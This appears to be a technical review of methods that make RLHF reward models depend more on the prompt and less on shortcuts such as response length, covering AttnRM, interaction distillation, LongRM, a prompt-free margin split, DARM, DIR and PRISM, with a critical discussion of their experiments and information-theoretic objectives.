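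Dangal and Shakya intervened by increasing attention to punctuation and short function words in several small models, by 16% to 24% where they checked, and predictions did not improve overall. Their experiment is only loosely analogous to AttnRM, which increases attention to relevant text and lets the rest of the network adapt during training. However, training directly on a measure can weaken any link it had with influence, and none of these correlations come from models trained to have high attention.

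AttnRM's results leave the question open. In the diet example, its score for the irrelevant response fell from 2.89 to 1.57, a much larger drop than the standard model's. This shows sensitivity to relevance, but that sensitivity may lower both scores in a pair equally. The RPR test would have measured the effect on rankings, but Dou and colleagues report it only for the standard reward model. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, presents a method that acts on the relationship between the prompt and the score instead of on attention.

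### Copying attention from a smaller model

Zang's interaction distillation also changes attention, but its target comes from another model. Zang blames prompt neglect partly on the one-way attention of language models. One-way attention does prevent the prompt's tokens from attending to the response. But Zang's claim that it keeps a reward model from interacting with earlier tokens is not quite right, because the last token can attend to everything before it. Ordinary reward models also process the two responses separately, so how they process one can't depend on the other.

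The teacher is DeBERTa-large, a much smaller language model in which every token can attend to every other. Zang first trained it on SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. During reward-model training, the teacher receives both responses, each with its prompt, as one long sequence. This produces a map of attention within each prompt-response sequence and between the two. The method computes a corresponding map from the reward model's last layer, as if its tokens could also attend in all directions, and adds the distance between the maps to the loss:

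Bradley-Terry loss + η × distance between the attention maps.

The results were best with η between 0.8 and 1. The teacher is needed only during training, where it adds about 5% to the time per batch. After training, the reward model scores each response separately with ordinary one-way attention, so it never carries out most of the attention it learned to imitate. Any benefit must come from changes to its internal representations.

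The average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HH rose from 64.83% to 68.08% across six out-of-distribution test sets. The largest gain was on reasoning, from 61.42% to 67.23%, while helpfulness on RMB rose by only 0.4 points. After PPO, the win rate against the standard reward model was 61% on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summarisation.

Removing the part of the loss that matches attention within each sequence lowered the average win rate on the two dialogue tasks by 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for the part that matches it between sequences. Zang takes this as evidence that attention to the prompt matters more than comparing the responses. But the within-sequence part also covers attention between response tokens and between prompt tokens, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of attention to the prompt. As with NormBT, the gain on reasoning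 could come from better use of the response alone. Zang did not test whether the margin changes when the prompt does.

### Prompts above 4,000 tokens

If reward models neglect earlier parts of a conversation, long prompts should be especially hard for them. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four models on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning problems, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well on prompts under 1,000 tokens, and the best was right nearly 100% of the time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50% accuracy.

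The judges were language models that read both responses and wrote a verdict with an explanation, not reward models in the sense of r(x, y), and a verdict can fail in ways that a score can't. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens, although a judge that ignored the prompt and guessed would be right half the time. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs the judges often broke the required output format or gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts. The threshold of 4,000 tokens also isn't general. On the wider benchmark, the same Llama model was right 74.9% of the time at 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 80.8% at 128,000.

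Similar or contradictory statements may cause more difficulty than length alone. In Liu's retrieval task, one small model stayed at least 96% accurate with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When the filler contained statements in the same form as the fact the model had to retrieve, some of which contradicted it, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. A long conversation in which the user changes their mind might be more like the second case.

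Tang and colleagues also compared the judges' attention with a gradient-based measure of influence. Some tokens that strongly influenced the output got little attention, while irrelevant ones got a lot. This is another reason not to treat low attention as proof that a judge ignored a token.

Tang and colleagues address this by building long training examples with reliable labels. They find the passages that matter, have a strong model judge the responses from those passages alone, and then put the remaining text back. A second stage trains the judge to prefer verdicts that agree with their explanations. On the full benchmark, one seven-billion-parameter judge improved from 27.5% to 43.7% (random choice would score 37.5%). Much of that gain may come from the judge producing valid verdicts more often. When Tang and colleagues adapted the data to two reward models that return a single score,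 accuracy rose by only about 2 points. They attribute the small gain partly to the models' already high accuracy on long prompts.

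## Splitting the reward margin into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part

AttnRM and interaction distillation try to change the margin indirectly, through the reward model's attention. Mao and colleagues instead estimate how much of the margin would remain if the reward model had no information about the prompt, and use that estimate to decide which pairs to train on. They were motivated by the prompt-swap experiment, in which QRM-Llama3-8B's margins stayed roughly the same when the prompts were replaced with others from its training data.

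### What the prompt swap measured

QRM-Llama3-8B is not a plain Bradley-Terry model. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, took a reward model that had learned from the Bradley-Terry loss, froze it, and added small layers that predict 19 ratings of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Another network reads only the prompt and sets how much each rating counts. Its weights g_k(x) are positive and add up to one. If q_k is the expected value of rating k, and we leave aside a correction for verbosity, the margin is

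sum over k of g_k(x) × [q_k(x, y1) − q_k(x, y2)].

The prompt can therefore change the margin through the weights even if it doesn't affect the ratings. Suppose the formal definition of armed robbery rates 0.3 higher on correctness and the casual explanation rates 0.3 higher on helpfulness. Weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on helpfulness give a margin of +0.18, and swapping the weights gives −0.18. But if one response rates higher on every attribute, no choice of weights can reverse the ranking.

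The rating layers learned from numerical ratings, so the experiment can't show that the Bradley-Terry loss causes the problem. Its results fit the broader explanation that a function of the response alone can reproduce either ratings or preferences if each response has only one prompt.

Mao and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of the margins under other prompts. The mean can be close to the original margin even when the individual margins vary widely. If the original margin is 2, for example, margins of 6 and −2 under two other prompts also average 2. A mean close to the original margin does suggest that unrelated prompts do not generally shrink the margin towards zero.

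### The right margin under an unrelated prompt

The margin arguably should shrink when neither response answers the prompt, though this isn't obvious. If labellers were given a question about tax law and two answers about baking bread, many would see no reason to prefer either. If their choices split evenly, the correct Bradley-Terry margin would be zero. Mao and colleagues seem to reason similarly, because in one simulation they give two responses the same prompt-related score when neither suits the prompt better.

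A margin of zero isn't right for every pair. If one response explains how to make a weapon and the other declines to, the refusal is better under the tax question too. Labellers might also prefer the shorter of two useless answers because it takes less time to read, even if the longer one was better under its own prompt. Ordinary preference datasets contain few human choices between responses that don't answer the prompt, so there is little evidence about what the average margin should be.

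A reward model rarely has to rank two irrelevant responses, so the margin under an unrelated prompt is useful mainly for interpreting the margin under the original prompt. If a longer response still scores 2 higher when neither response has anything to do with the prompt, its length may well contribute about 2 to the margin under its own prompt. This inference assumes that the contributions of length and suitability are additive, and Mao and colleagues' method rests on the same assumption.

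### A definition from information theory

Let M(x) be the margin between two fixed responses under prompt x. Mao and colleagues split it into

M(x) = F + R(x),

where F is the prompt-free part and R(x) is the prompt-related part. This equation alone does not determine F. If the margin is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, F could be 2, with prompt-related parts of +1 and −1, or it could be 1, with prompt-related parts of 2 and 0.

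Mao and colleagues reject defining F as the difference between the two responses' average scores over all prompts, because rare prompts with extreme scores can dominate an average. In their example, response A scores a million under prompts that come up 0.1% of the time and 0 under all others, while response B scores 0 under the rare prompts and 1 under the others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. They also object that scores under different prompts can have different offsets. This objection is weaker, because the offsets cancel if both averages use the same prompts in the same proportions.

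They want F to reflect the choices the reward model would make, so that a few enormous margins can't decide it. In their slides, Mao and colleagues describe F as showing which response the reward model prefers when the prompt is unknown, and R(x) as the extra information that comes from knowing the prompt. To make this precise, they draw a pair and a prompt from the dataset and consider four random labels, each like the toss of a weighted coin:

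| Label | Probability of favouring y1 |
|---|---|
| Full | sigmoid(M(x)) |
| Hidden-prompt | average of sigmoid(M(x′)) over the possible prompts x′ |
| Prompt-related | sigmoid(R(x)) |
| Prompt-free | sigmoid(F) |

The split has to satisfy two conditions on mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one label reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero when the labels are independent. The conditions are

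I(prompt-related; hidden-prompt) = 0,

I(prompt-free; hidden-prompt) = I(prompt-free; full).

Under the first condition, the prompt-related label provides no information about which response the model scores higher when the prompt is hidden. Under the second, the prompt-free label shares no more information with the full label than with the hidden-prompt label, so it contains nothing that depends on the prompt.

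These conditions still allow a useless split. For example, R(x) = M(x) + 1,000 and F = −1,000 add up to M(x), but the prompt-related label then almost always favours y1 and the prompt-free label almost always favours y2. Labels that barely vary carry almost no information, so all the mutual information terms are essentially zero and both conditions hold. Mao and colleagues exclude such splits by also maximising the entropy of the prompt-related label. Entropy measures how uncertain a label is, and for a label with two values it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both values are equally likely.

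If F depends only on the responses, the second condition holds, because for a given pair the prompt-free coin has the same weighting under every prompt. The first condition also holds if F makes sigmoid(R(x)) average 1/2 over the possible prompts for each pair. The prompt-related label is then a fair coin once the pair is known, and the hidden-prompt label can't help predict it because it depends only on the pair. The prompt-related label also favours each response half the time overall, so it has the maximum entropy of 1 bit.

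This argument shows that the split is optimal, but not that it is unique. The conditions concern averages over the whole dataset, so a split could favour y1 on some pairs and y2 on others and still be optimal if these biases cancelled out and were uncorrelated with the model's hidden-prompt preferences. Balancing the split within every pair is a sensible choice, but the information-theoretic conditions do not require it.

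### Solving for the prompt-free part

Substituting M(x) − F for R(x) gives the equation that the method solves for each pair:

average over prompts of sigmoid(M(x) − F) = 1/2.

The average on the left side falls steadily as F rises, so a binary search finds the solution. The search starts with an interval wide enough to contain any possible margin and computes the average at its midpoint. If the average is above 1/2, F must be larger, so the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. It stops when the interval is narrow enough.

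If two equally likely prompts give margins of 3 and 1, F is 2. Subtracting F leaves prompt-related parts of +1 and −1, whose sigmoids, 0.73 and 0.27, average exactly 1/2. In the example with the million-point score, F is about −1, so B is correctly ahead. The rare prompts have limited influence, however large their margins are, because the sigmoid can never exceed 1.

The definition also gives sensible results for the toy examples. The two bread answers have a margin of 1 under every prompt, so F is 1 and the prompt-related part is 0. The two explanations of armed robbery have margins of +2 and −2 under equally likely prompts, so F is 0 and the whole margin is prompt-related.

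### The weight of the original prompt

Everything changes if the prompts are not equally likely. Give the prompt with a margin of 3 a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.1. F rises to about 2.84, since

0.9 × sigmoid(0.16) + 0.1 × sigmoid(−1.84) ≈ 0.5.

Only 0.16 of the first margin now counts as prompt-related. For the armed-robbery pair, F is 1.79 if the legal prompt has a weight of 0.9. Almost all of the margin of 2 then counts as prompt-free, even though the model reverses its ranking when the prompt changes.

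The weights are supposed to be P(x | y1, y2), the probability that the prompt was x given the two responses. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to how common the prompt is multiplied by how likely it is to produce those responses. But a response is usually far more likely under its own prompt than under any other. If two responses have 200 tokens in total, and each token is on average 10% more probable under the original prompt, the original prompt is nearly 200 million times more likely than an equally common alternative. F would then almost equal the original margin, whatever scores the reward model gives under other prompts.

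When the responses come from a language model they can run, Mao and colleagues use its actual token probabilities, and the weight will nearly always concentrate on the original prompt. For other datasets, they avoid this concentration by using fixed weights instead of calculating the probabilities. They give the original prompt a weight p and divide the rest equally among K − 1 other prompts, so each gets (1 − p)/(K − 1). (The printed formula subtracts F only in the term for the original prompt. This must be a misprint, since the equation would not always have a solution.) The fixed weights are practical, but p is chosen rather than estimated.

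The choice of p can determine how much of the margin counts as prompt-free. If a reward model gives a margin of 3 under the original prompt and zero under all others, which is arguably ideal behaviour, F is about 0.2 with p = 0.1 and about 2.8 with p = 0.9. Mao and colleagues discuss the extreme case of p = 1, where the whole margin counts as prompt-free. They defend it as a pessimistic estimate because, without evidence from other prompts, the preference might be spurious. They list the clustering algorithm and a moving-average weight as the settings specific to their method but give no value for p or K, so it is unclear how much their F differs from the ordinary margin in the experiments.

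### Choosing which pairs to train on

During training, the method calculates F for each sampled pair as the chosen response's prompt-free reward minus the rejected response's. If F is below a threshold, the pair goes into the next batch. Otherwise, the method puts it back for later. Once the batch is full, the method updates the reward model on it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry step. The method changes only which pairs contribute to the loss and when, and adds no penalty term.

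The threshold has to move because the scale of F changes a lot during training. After each step, a clustering algorithm divides all the values of F just calculated, including those of the deferred pairs, into a low group and a high group. The new threshold is

α × old threshold + (1 − α) × boundary between the groups,

with α set to 0.8 or 0.9. If the old threshold is 1, the new boundary is 2 and α is 0.9, the threshold rises to 1.1. This moving average keeps one unusual batch from shifting the threshold too far. The number of times a pair can return is also limited, so a pair that stays above the threshold may never contribute.

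Pairs below the threshold include those with negative F. When F = −2, for example, the reward model would score the rejected response higher without the prompt. Mao and colleagues argue that training on such a pair helps because it must either strengthen the prompt-related part or weaken the prompt-free preference for the rejected response. If F and R(x) are both large, the pair's gradient is already close to zero, so deferring it loses little. They worry about pairs with a large F and a small R(x), where the chosen response scores higher mainly for reasons unrelated to the prompt and another update might make this worse. The rule treats a large F the same way whether it comes from correct arithmetic or from padding.

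The earlier reward model that uses only length shows how the rule should work. In its data, the longer response wins 80% of the time. If b is the number of points the model adds to the longer response, ordinary training settles at b = 1.39. Under the new rule, F is +b when the longer response wins and −b when the shorter one wins, so the boundary lies near zero and only pairs where the shorter response wins enter the batch. These pairs push b down. When b gets close to zero, F no longer separates the two groups, so the other pairs enter the batch again and b starts to rise. The preference for length should therefore fluctuate around zero instead of settling at a positive value.

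The method needs no additional reward model, but it does need more computation. Calculating F for a pair requires scoring both responses under each of K prompts, and the method must do this even for deferred pairs.

A simpler rule would select pairs with a small ordinary margin. Mao and colleagues mention this idea as their starting point but don't include it among their baselines, which are ordinary training and RRM, a method that adds mismatched responses to the training data. Selecting by the ordinary margin would also have removed many easy pairs that the length shortcut gets right. Without a comparison to this rule, the results can't show that the improvement came from separating F from R(x), especially if p was high.

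### Two constructed datasets

Mao and colleagues first tested the method on two datasets that they built from SHP, the collection of Reddit comments, to contain known problems. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each one and measured preference accuracy on the four categories of RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
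|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased data, ordinary | 78.0% | 29.8% | 36.4% | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Length-biased data, prioritised | 86.8% | 31.1% | 45.1% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial prompts, ordinary | 80.7% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 46.4% |
| Adversarial prompts, prioritised | 84.3% | 30.9% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Original SHP pairs only, ordinary | 84.9% | 31.3% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 52.0% |

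In the length-biased dataset, the longer comment wins in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly raised F for those pairs and lowered it for the others, as expected if the model learns to reward length. With prioritised training, F stayed centred near zero for both groups while R(x) grew. Average accuracy rose by 5.2 points, well above the roughly one-point variation between runs, but nearly all the gain came from Chat and Safety. Accuracy on Chat Hard, which includes responses that differ subtly in how well they follow an instruction, rose by only 1.3 points and stayed far below chance.

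The adversarial-prompt dataset is more interesting because, unlike ordinary preference data, it includes the same two responses under different prompts with opposite labels. For a random half of SHP, Mao and colleagues added a copy of each pair with the labels reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. The instruction was to make the response as short as possible if the longer comment had originally won, and as long as possible if the shorter one had.

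Ordinary training on this dataset gave an average of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for the original pairs alone, and more than half of the drop was in Reasoning. A reward model could learn to follow the length instruction when there is one and otherwise judge as before, but Mao and colleagues explain that the copies are easier to learn than the originals, so the model comes to favour the originally rejected responses in general. Contrasting prompts are therefore not enough to make a small model use the prompt well, since it may learn the easy rule from one set of prompts and apply it to all of them.

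Part of the evidence for this explanation is ambiguous. Mao and colleagues found that F strongly favoured the originally rejected responses, but they calculate F from the prompts in the dataset, and many of those now contain a length instruction. A reward model that behaves perfectly could have a margin of +0.5 for the longer comment under plain prompts and −4 under prompts that ask for the shortest possible response. If half the sampled prompts are of each kind, F is −1.75, which favours the shorter comment because the model follows the instructions. This could matter in SHP if the longer comment usually wins, since most of the added instructions would then ask for brevity. The fall in RewardBench accuracy is better evidence that the model applied the rule too broadly.

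Prioritised training recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, reaching 51.6%. Mao and colleagues attribute the recovery to the priority given to the original pairs. The result shows that the method can protect a reward model from data that would distort it, but not that the model learned to use the prompt better, because a model trained without the copies was just as accurate. Checking whether the model followed length instructions on new pairs would have tested that directly.

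### RewardBench results on public datasets

For the main experiments, Mao and colleagues trained larger reward models on 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a mixture of public preference datasets, and separately on SHP. The average accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Base model and training data | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RLHFlow | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, RLHFlow | 66% | 70% | 75% |
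| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

These gains of nine or ten points over ordinary training are far larger than the variation between runs. The choice of clustering algorithm and α made little difference. Four combinations scored between 70% and 72% with the Llama model on SHP, so choosing the best settings on the test set can't explain much of the gain.

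Prioritised training may have helped partly by correcting a weakness in Mao and colleagues' baseline. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama model on a large mixture of public datasets using only the Bradley-Terry loss. It scored 99.4% on Chat, 65.1% on Chat Hard, 87.8% on Safety and 86.4% on Reasoning. Its average of 84.7% was nearly 13 points above Mao and colleagues' ordinary model and almost 3 points above their prioritised one, which did better only on Reasoning, at 89%. The training data may have differed, and Mao and colleagues used a learning rate more than four times as high. A well-tuned baseline might have gained much less from prioritised training.

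A more basic problem with using RewardBench to measure prompt dependence is that a reward model can evidently do very well on it with margins that depend mainly on the responses. The margins of QRM-Llama3-8B, which uses Dong and colleagues' reward model as its frozen base, barely moved when the prompt changed. Yet Dorka reports a RewardBench score of 91.2% for QRM-Llama3-8B, about nine points above the prioritised model. Higher accuracy in these experiments is good in itself, but it is weak evidence that the margins depend more on the prompt. Repeating the prompt swap on the newly trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models would have been more informative.

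### Effects on the language model

Mao and colleagues also used the reward models trained on SHP to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied best-of-N with N = 4 and N = 32, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses. For DPO, the language model answered a set of prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst answers to each as a training pair. AlpacaEval 2 then measured how often a judge preferred the final outputs to those of a reference model. Each cell gives the win rate with a statistical correction for length, followed by the raw win rate:

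| Use of the reward model | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5% / 38.8% | 39.5% / 40.9% | 40.6% / 42.3% |
| Best of 4 | 33.2% / 42.5% | 35.3% / 38.4% | 38.5% / 45.0% |
| Best of 32 | 35.8% / 45.1% | 41.1% / 44.9% | 44.7% / 48.3% |

Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the length-corrected win rate more than the raw one in every row. For the best of 32, the corrected rate rose by 8.9 points and the raw rate by 3.2. The ordinary reward model apparently selected long answers that lost much of their advantage after length correction, and prioritised training reduced this tendency. This reduction is useful and expected from the length-biased test, but it could happen without any better use of the prompt. The method clearly outperformed RRM for best-of-N but not for DPO, where the 1.1-point advantage in the corrected win rate is within the variation between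 runs.

MT-Bench asks a question and then a follow-up. After DPO, the language model scored 7.83 on the first turn and 6.51 on the second with the ordinary reward model, 8.35 and 7.46 with RRM, and 8.44 and 8.03 with prioritised training. Scores improved most on the second turn, where a good answer has to take the earlier conversation into account. A reward model that used more of the prompt could produce this pattern, but so could one that discouraged padding, if long first answers make the follow-up harder to handle.

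### When the two parts do not add up

The main limitation Mao and colleagues acknowledge is the additive split. A real reward model may combine the prompt and the response differently, in which case F and R(x) need not match any true division of the score. Mao and colleagues therefore do not use R(x) as a reward in its own right, and they use F only to select training pairs.

Even when the equation has a solution for every pair, F may not correspond to a score for each response. For example, under three equally likely prompts, response A's reward might exceed B's by 10, 0 and 0, and B's might exceed C's by 0, 10 and 0. F is 1.1 for each of these pairs. A's reward would then exceed C's by 10, 10 and 0, and F for that pair is 8.9. If each response had its own prompt-free score, F for A and C would be the sum of the other two values, 2.2. This hardly affects training, because the method handles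 each pair separately, but it is another reason not to read F as a measure of how good a response is by itself.

To test whether the selection rule still works when an assumption behind it is wrong, Mao and colleagues simulated a reward model that multiplies its two parts. The prompt-free part is the response's length divided by the average length. The prompt-related part is about 1 for the response that suits the prompt better and 0.1 for the other, or 0.5 for both if they suit it equally. If the chosen response is 1.5 times the average length and the rejected one is half the average length, the margin is 1.45 when the prompt favours the chosen response, 0.5 when it favours neither and −0.35 when it favours the rejected one. The contribution of length depends on the prompt, so no single value of F can describe it.

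They applied the method to this artificial model with the prompts and responses from SHP. Most pairs in which the shorter response had won received low values of F, so prioritised training would have favoured the pairs that contradict the length shortcut. This is a fairly easy test, because length affected every score and there was no other shortcut or response-only quality to confuse with it.

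## Rewarding information shared between the prompt and the score

Mao and colleagues use their split of the margin only to choose which pairs to train on. DARM, which Liu and colleagues presented in July 2026, puts prompt dependence into the training objective. It adds a term that rewards the model for conditional mutual information between the prompt and the score, which is the information they share that the response doesn't already provide.

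### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another for someone who already knows a third thing. For a reward model it is

I(prompt; reward | response) = H(reward | response) − H(reward | prompt, response),

where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, for someone who knows B. The same quantity is the average of

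log2 [p(reward | prompt, response) / p(reward | response)].

Suppose a response scores 7 under one prompt and 2 under another, and the two prompts are equally likely. Learning the prompt then removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the score. If the response scores 4 under both prompts, learning the prompt removes no uncertainty. A shortcut that depends only on the response, such as length, can't increase the shared information by itself, because the response already determines its length.

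Ordinary training maximises something broader. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* shows that lowering the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the information that the preference shares with the prompt and the two responses together. A standard identity splits that information in two:

I(preference; prompt, responses) = I(preference; responses) + I(preference; prompt | responses).

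The Bradley-Terry loss falls when either term on the right grows, so a reward model can lower the loss while neglecting the prompt. DARM's extra term resembles the last one, but it concerns the score of one response instead of the preference between two.

### Pairs that hardly depend on the prompt

Liu and colleagues argue that training pairs encourage a reward model to ignore the prompt, and make it less accurate, when the quality of the responses depends only weakly on the prompt. For example, if one of two answers adds 17 and 25 to get 32, the error is visible without the prompt.

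Prompt-independent pairs don't train the model to use the prompt, but they don't necessarily outweigh the other pairs. Suppose that 90% of pairs are prompt-independent and the model already separates them by a margin of 3, while the other 10% need the prompt and have a margin near 0. With the weights from the Bradley-Terry gradient, 0.047 and 0.5, the 10% supply more than half of the total weight. However, the model can also fit those pairs by memorising them or by finding some other feature of the responses. The diagnosis is therefore plausible but incomplete. A large share of prompt-independent pairs does more harm when the model can fit the remaining pairs without using the prompt.

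Liu and colleagues report that DARM scored responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and that RLHF with DARM produced better-aligned language models. In their ablations, every component of the method was necessary.

### Why the data need mismatched prompts

If each response in a dataset appears under only one prompt, I(prompt; reward | response) is zero for every reward model, including a perfect one. The response already determines the prompt, so knowing the prompt adds no information about the reward. A method therefore has to score responses under mismatched prompts as well to get a nonzero value.

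*UpSkill* (2026) uses such a calculation to train a language model to produce different kinds of responses to the same prompt, depending on an extra input called a skill. It divides each token's probability under the skill in use by its average probability under all N skills, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The equivalent for a reward model would compare the score's probability under the original prompt with its average probability under many prompts. *UpSkill* can average over every skill because there are few, but a reward model's designer can only average over a sample of prompts.

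*InfoPO* (2025) applies conditional mutual information to preference training, using a lower bound called InfoNCE that can be computed from samples. Applying this bound to reward models would mean guessing which of K prompts produced a score, given the score and the response. Better guesses raise the bound, up to a maximum of log2 K, or 3 bits with eight prompts.

The estimate also depends on the precision of the scores. If eight equally likely prompts give eight different scores, the exact score identifies the prompt, so the two share 3 bits of information even if the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place. An estimator needs some noise or rounding, and the amount determines how far apart scores must be to count as different.

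### The offset loophole

A reward model can raise I(prompt; reward | response) without changing any ranking by adding a prompt offset c(x) to every score. With eight prompts and eight well-separated offsets, even a model that otherwise ignores the prompt reaches the maximum of 3 bits. The offsets leave every margin and the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the main objective does not penalize them.

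The on-topic bonus from the bread example also raises the information shared between the prompt and the score, but it shows only whether the prompt matches the response. With one matching prompt among eight, it provides 0.54 bits. Released reward models already behave somewhat like this, since most responses score highest under their own prompts. The raw-score objective would therefore reward a model for relevance it may already detect, and reward it several times more for an offset that does nothing.

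One repair is to subtract from each score the average score of several responses to the same prompt, which removes the offset. A more direct repair is to replace the score with the margin:

I(prompt; margin | response 1, response 2).

Offsets cancel here, and so does an on-topic bonus that both responses receive. The bread answers have a margin of 1 under both prompts, so they contribute 0 bits. The two explanations of armed robbery have margins of +2 and −2, so they contribute 1 bit.

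Replacing the exact margin with a preference label, drawn with probability sigmoid(margin), may work even better. Margins of +1 and −1 then give 0.16 bits, while margins of +3 and +1 give 0.07. Both pairs differ by 2, but the objective rewards the difference more when it reverses the ranking.

Liu and colleagues define DARM's regularizer on the predicted reward, not the margin, so whether the loophole applies depends on whether the regularizer's estimator removes offsets. The reported accuracy gains are some evidence that DARM does more than add offsets, because an offset alone cannot change preference accuracy. The gains don't show that the margins depend more on the prompt, since a regularizer can improve a network in other ways.

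The margin version, however, rewards changes in the margin whether or not they are correct. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains the ranking under the original prompt, but the mismatched prompts have no labels, so a model could earn the reward by ranking responses arbitrarily under those prompts. For the answers with the right and wrong sums, the correct margin is nearly constant across prompts, so rewarding variation pushes the model towards error. These are the pairs that motivated DARM. Applying the margin version equally to all pairs would be a mistake unless the mismatched prompts come with some indication of which response is better.

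### DIR: removing information about a named feature

The opposite strategy is to name a feature that the score should not depend on, such as length, and remove information about it. DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, maximises

I(preference; prompt, responses) − λ × I(preference; b),

where b is a label for the unwanted feature. For length, b records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

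Neither term is practical to calculate exactly, so DIR replaces each with a bound. For the first, it uses the Barber-Agakov lower bound, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct preference, plus a constant. This average is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss, so this half of DIR is ordinary reward-model training.

For the second, DIR trains a small classifier q to guess b from h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected), the difference between the reward model's internal states. Writing this difference as d, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) is

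average of log q(b | d) with the real labels − average of log q(b | d) with the labels shuffled among pairs.

If the classifier is 90% confident and right 90% of the time on balanced labels, the bound is 1.27 bits, while the true information is 0.53 bits. Both are zero when the classifier can only guess. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier do worse. The printed loss has a minus sign that would reward the leak, presumably a misprint. The bound is reliable only if the classifier is good, because a poor one may miss remaining information.

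Because the chosen response always comes first in the subtraction, the classifier could learn nothing about length from a model whose internal states differed only in how well each response suited its prompt. Such a model would incur no penalty, even if the longer response were usually better.

The main length experiment used Skywork-Preference, a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. On RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR. That was the lowest of the methods compared, but most of the correlation remained.

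Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 62.8% on nine benchmarks before PPO, 66.2% after PPO with DIR's reward model, and 63.3% after PPO with the open Skywork reward model. A single trivia test accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points gained with DIR. IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as word limits, is more relevant. The language model scored 78.0% on it with DIR's reward model and 70.1% with Skywork's. This gain could come from less pressure to write at length, even if DIR's reward model uses the prompt no better than Skywork's.

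The effect of a stronger penalty is more informative. RM-Bench calls a pair easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Penalty weight | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| λ = 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The gain on hard pairs is large, but the loss on easy pairs almost cancels it, so the average of the three levels is about 70% in both rows. Accuracy fell slightly on normal pairs, which are the best check of how well the model judges content because style can't decide them. The stronger penalty changed how much style counted but apparently didn't improve the judgement of content. On RewardBench, λ = 10 lowered accuracy significantly.

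DIR also worked against features that the researchers had planted. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the responses in a training set, favouring the chosen ones. When they added the phrase to the rejected responses in test pairs, the reward model trained with DIR was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for ordinary training. In another test, a reward model trained on data with spurious labels preferred a list-formatted response 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced this to 52.0%, close to the 50% that the researchers considered ideal. Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three of RewardBench's four categories and fell by 5.3 points in the fourth.

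### PRISM and DynaCF

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise several features at once with a method called PRISM. Simple rules measure some features, such as length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy. When two responses have similar features, PRISM subtracts a small amount from the margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss, so those pairs need a wider margin to reach the same loss. With the weights used, this can increase a pair's influence by only about 10%. A further term penalises the correlation between scores and each feature across a batch. GPT-4o also rates helpfulness, and it is odd to remove that from a reward model.

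PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench and 71.0% on RM-Bench, and the rewards it assigned had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its RM-Bench accuracy was 90.6% on easy pairs and 46.9% on hard ones, so style still had a strong effect on its rankings. This may be partly because PRISM had no feature for formatting. But prompt offsets can also hide a preference for length when the correlation is computed across prompts. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while the two responses to another have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score is exactly zero, although the longer response wins by 1 point under both prompts. DIR's correlation of 0.468 is ambiguous for the same reason. Correlating the difference in length between responses to the same prompt with their reward margin would remove the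 ambiguity.

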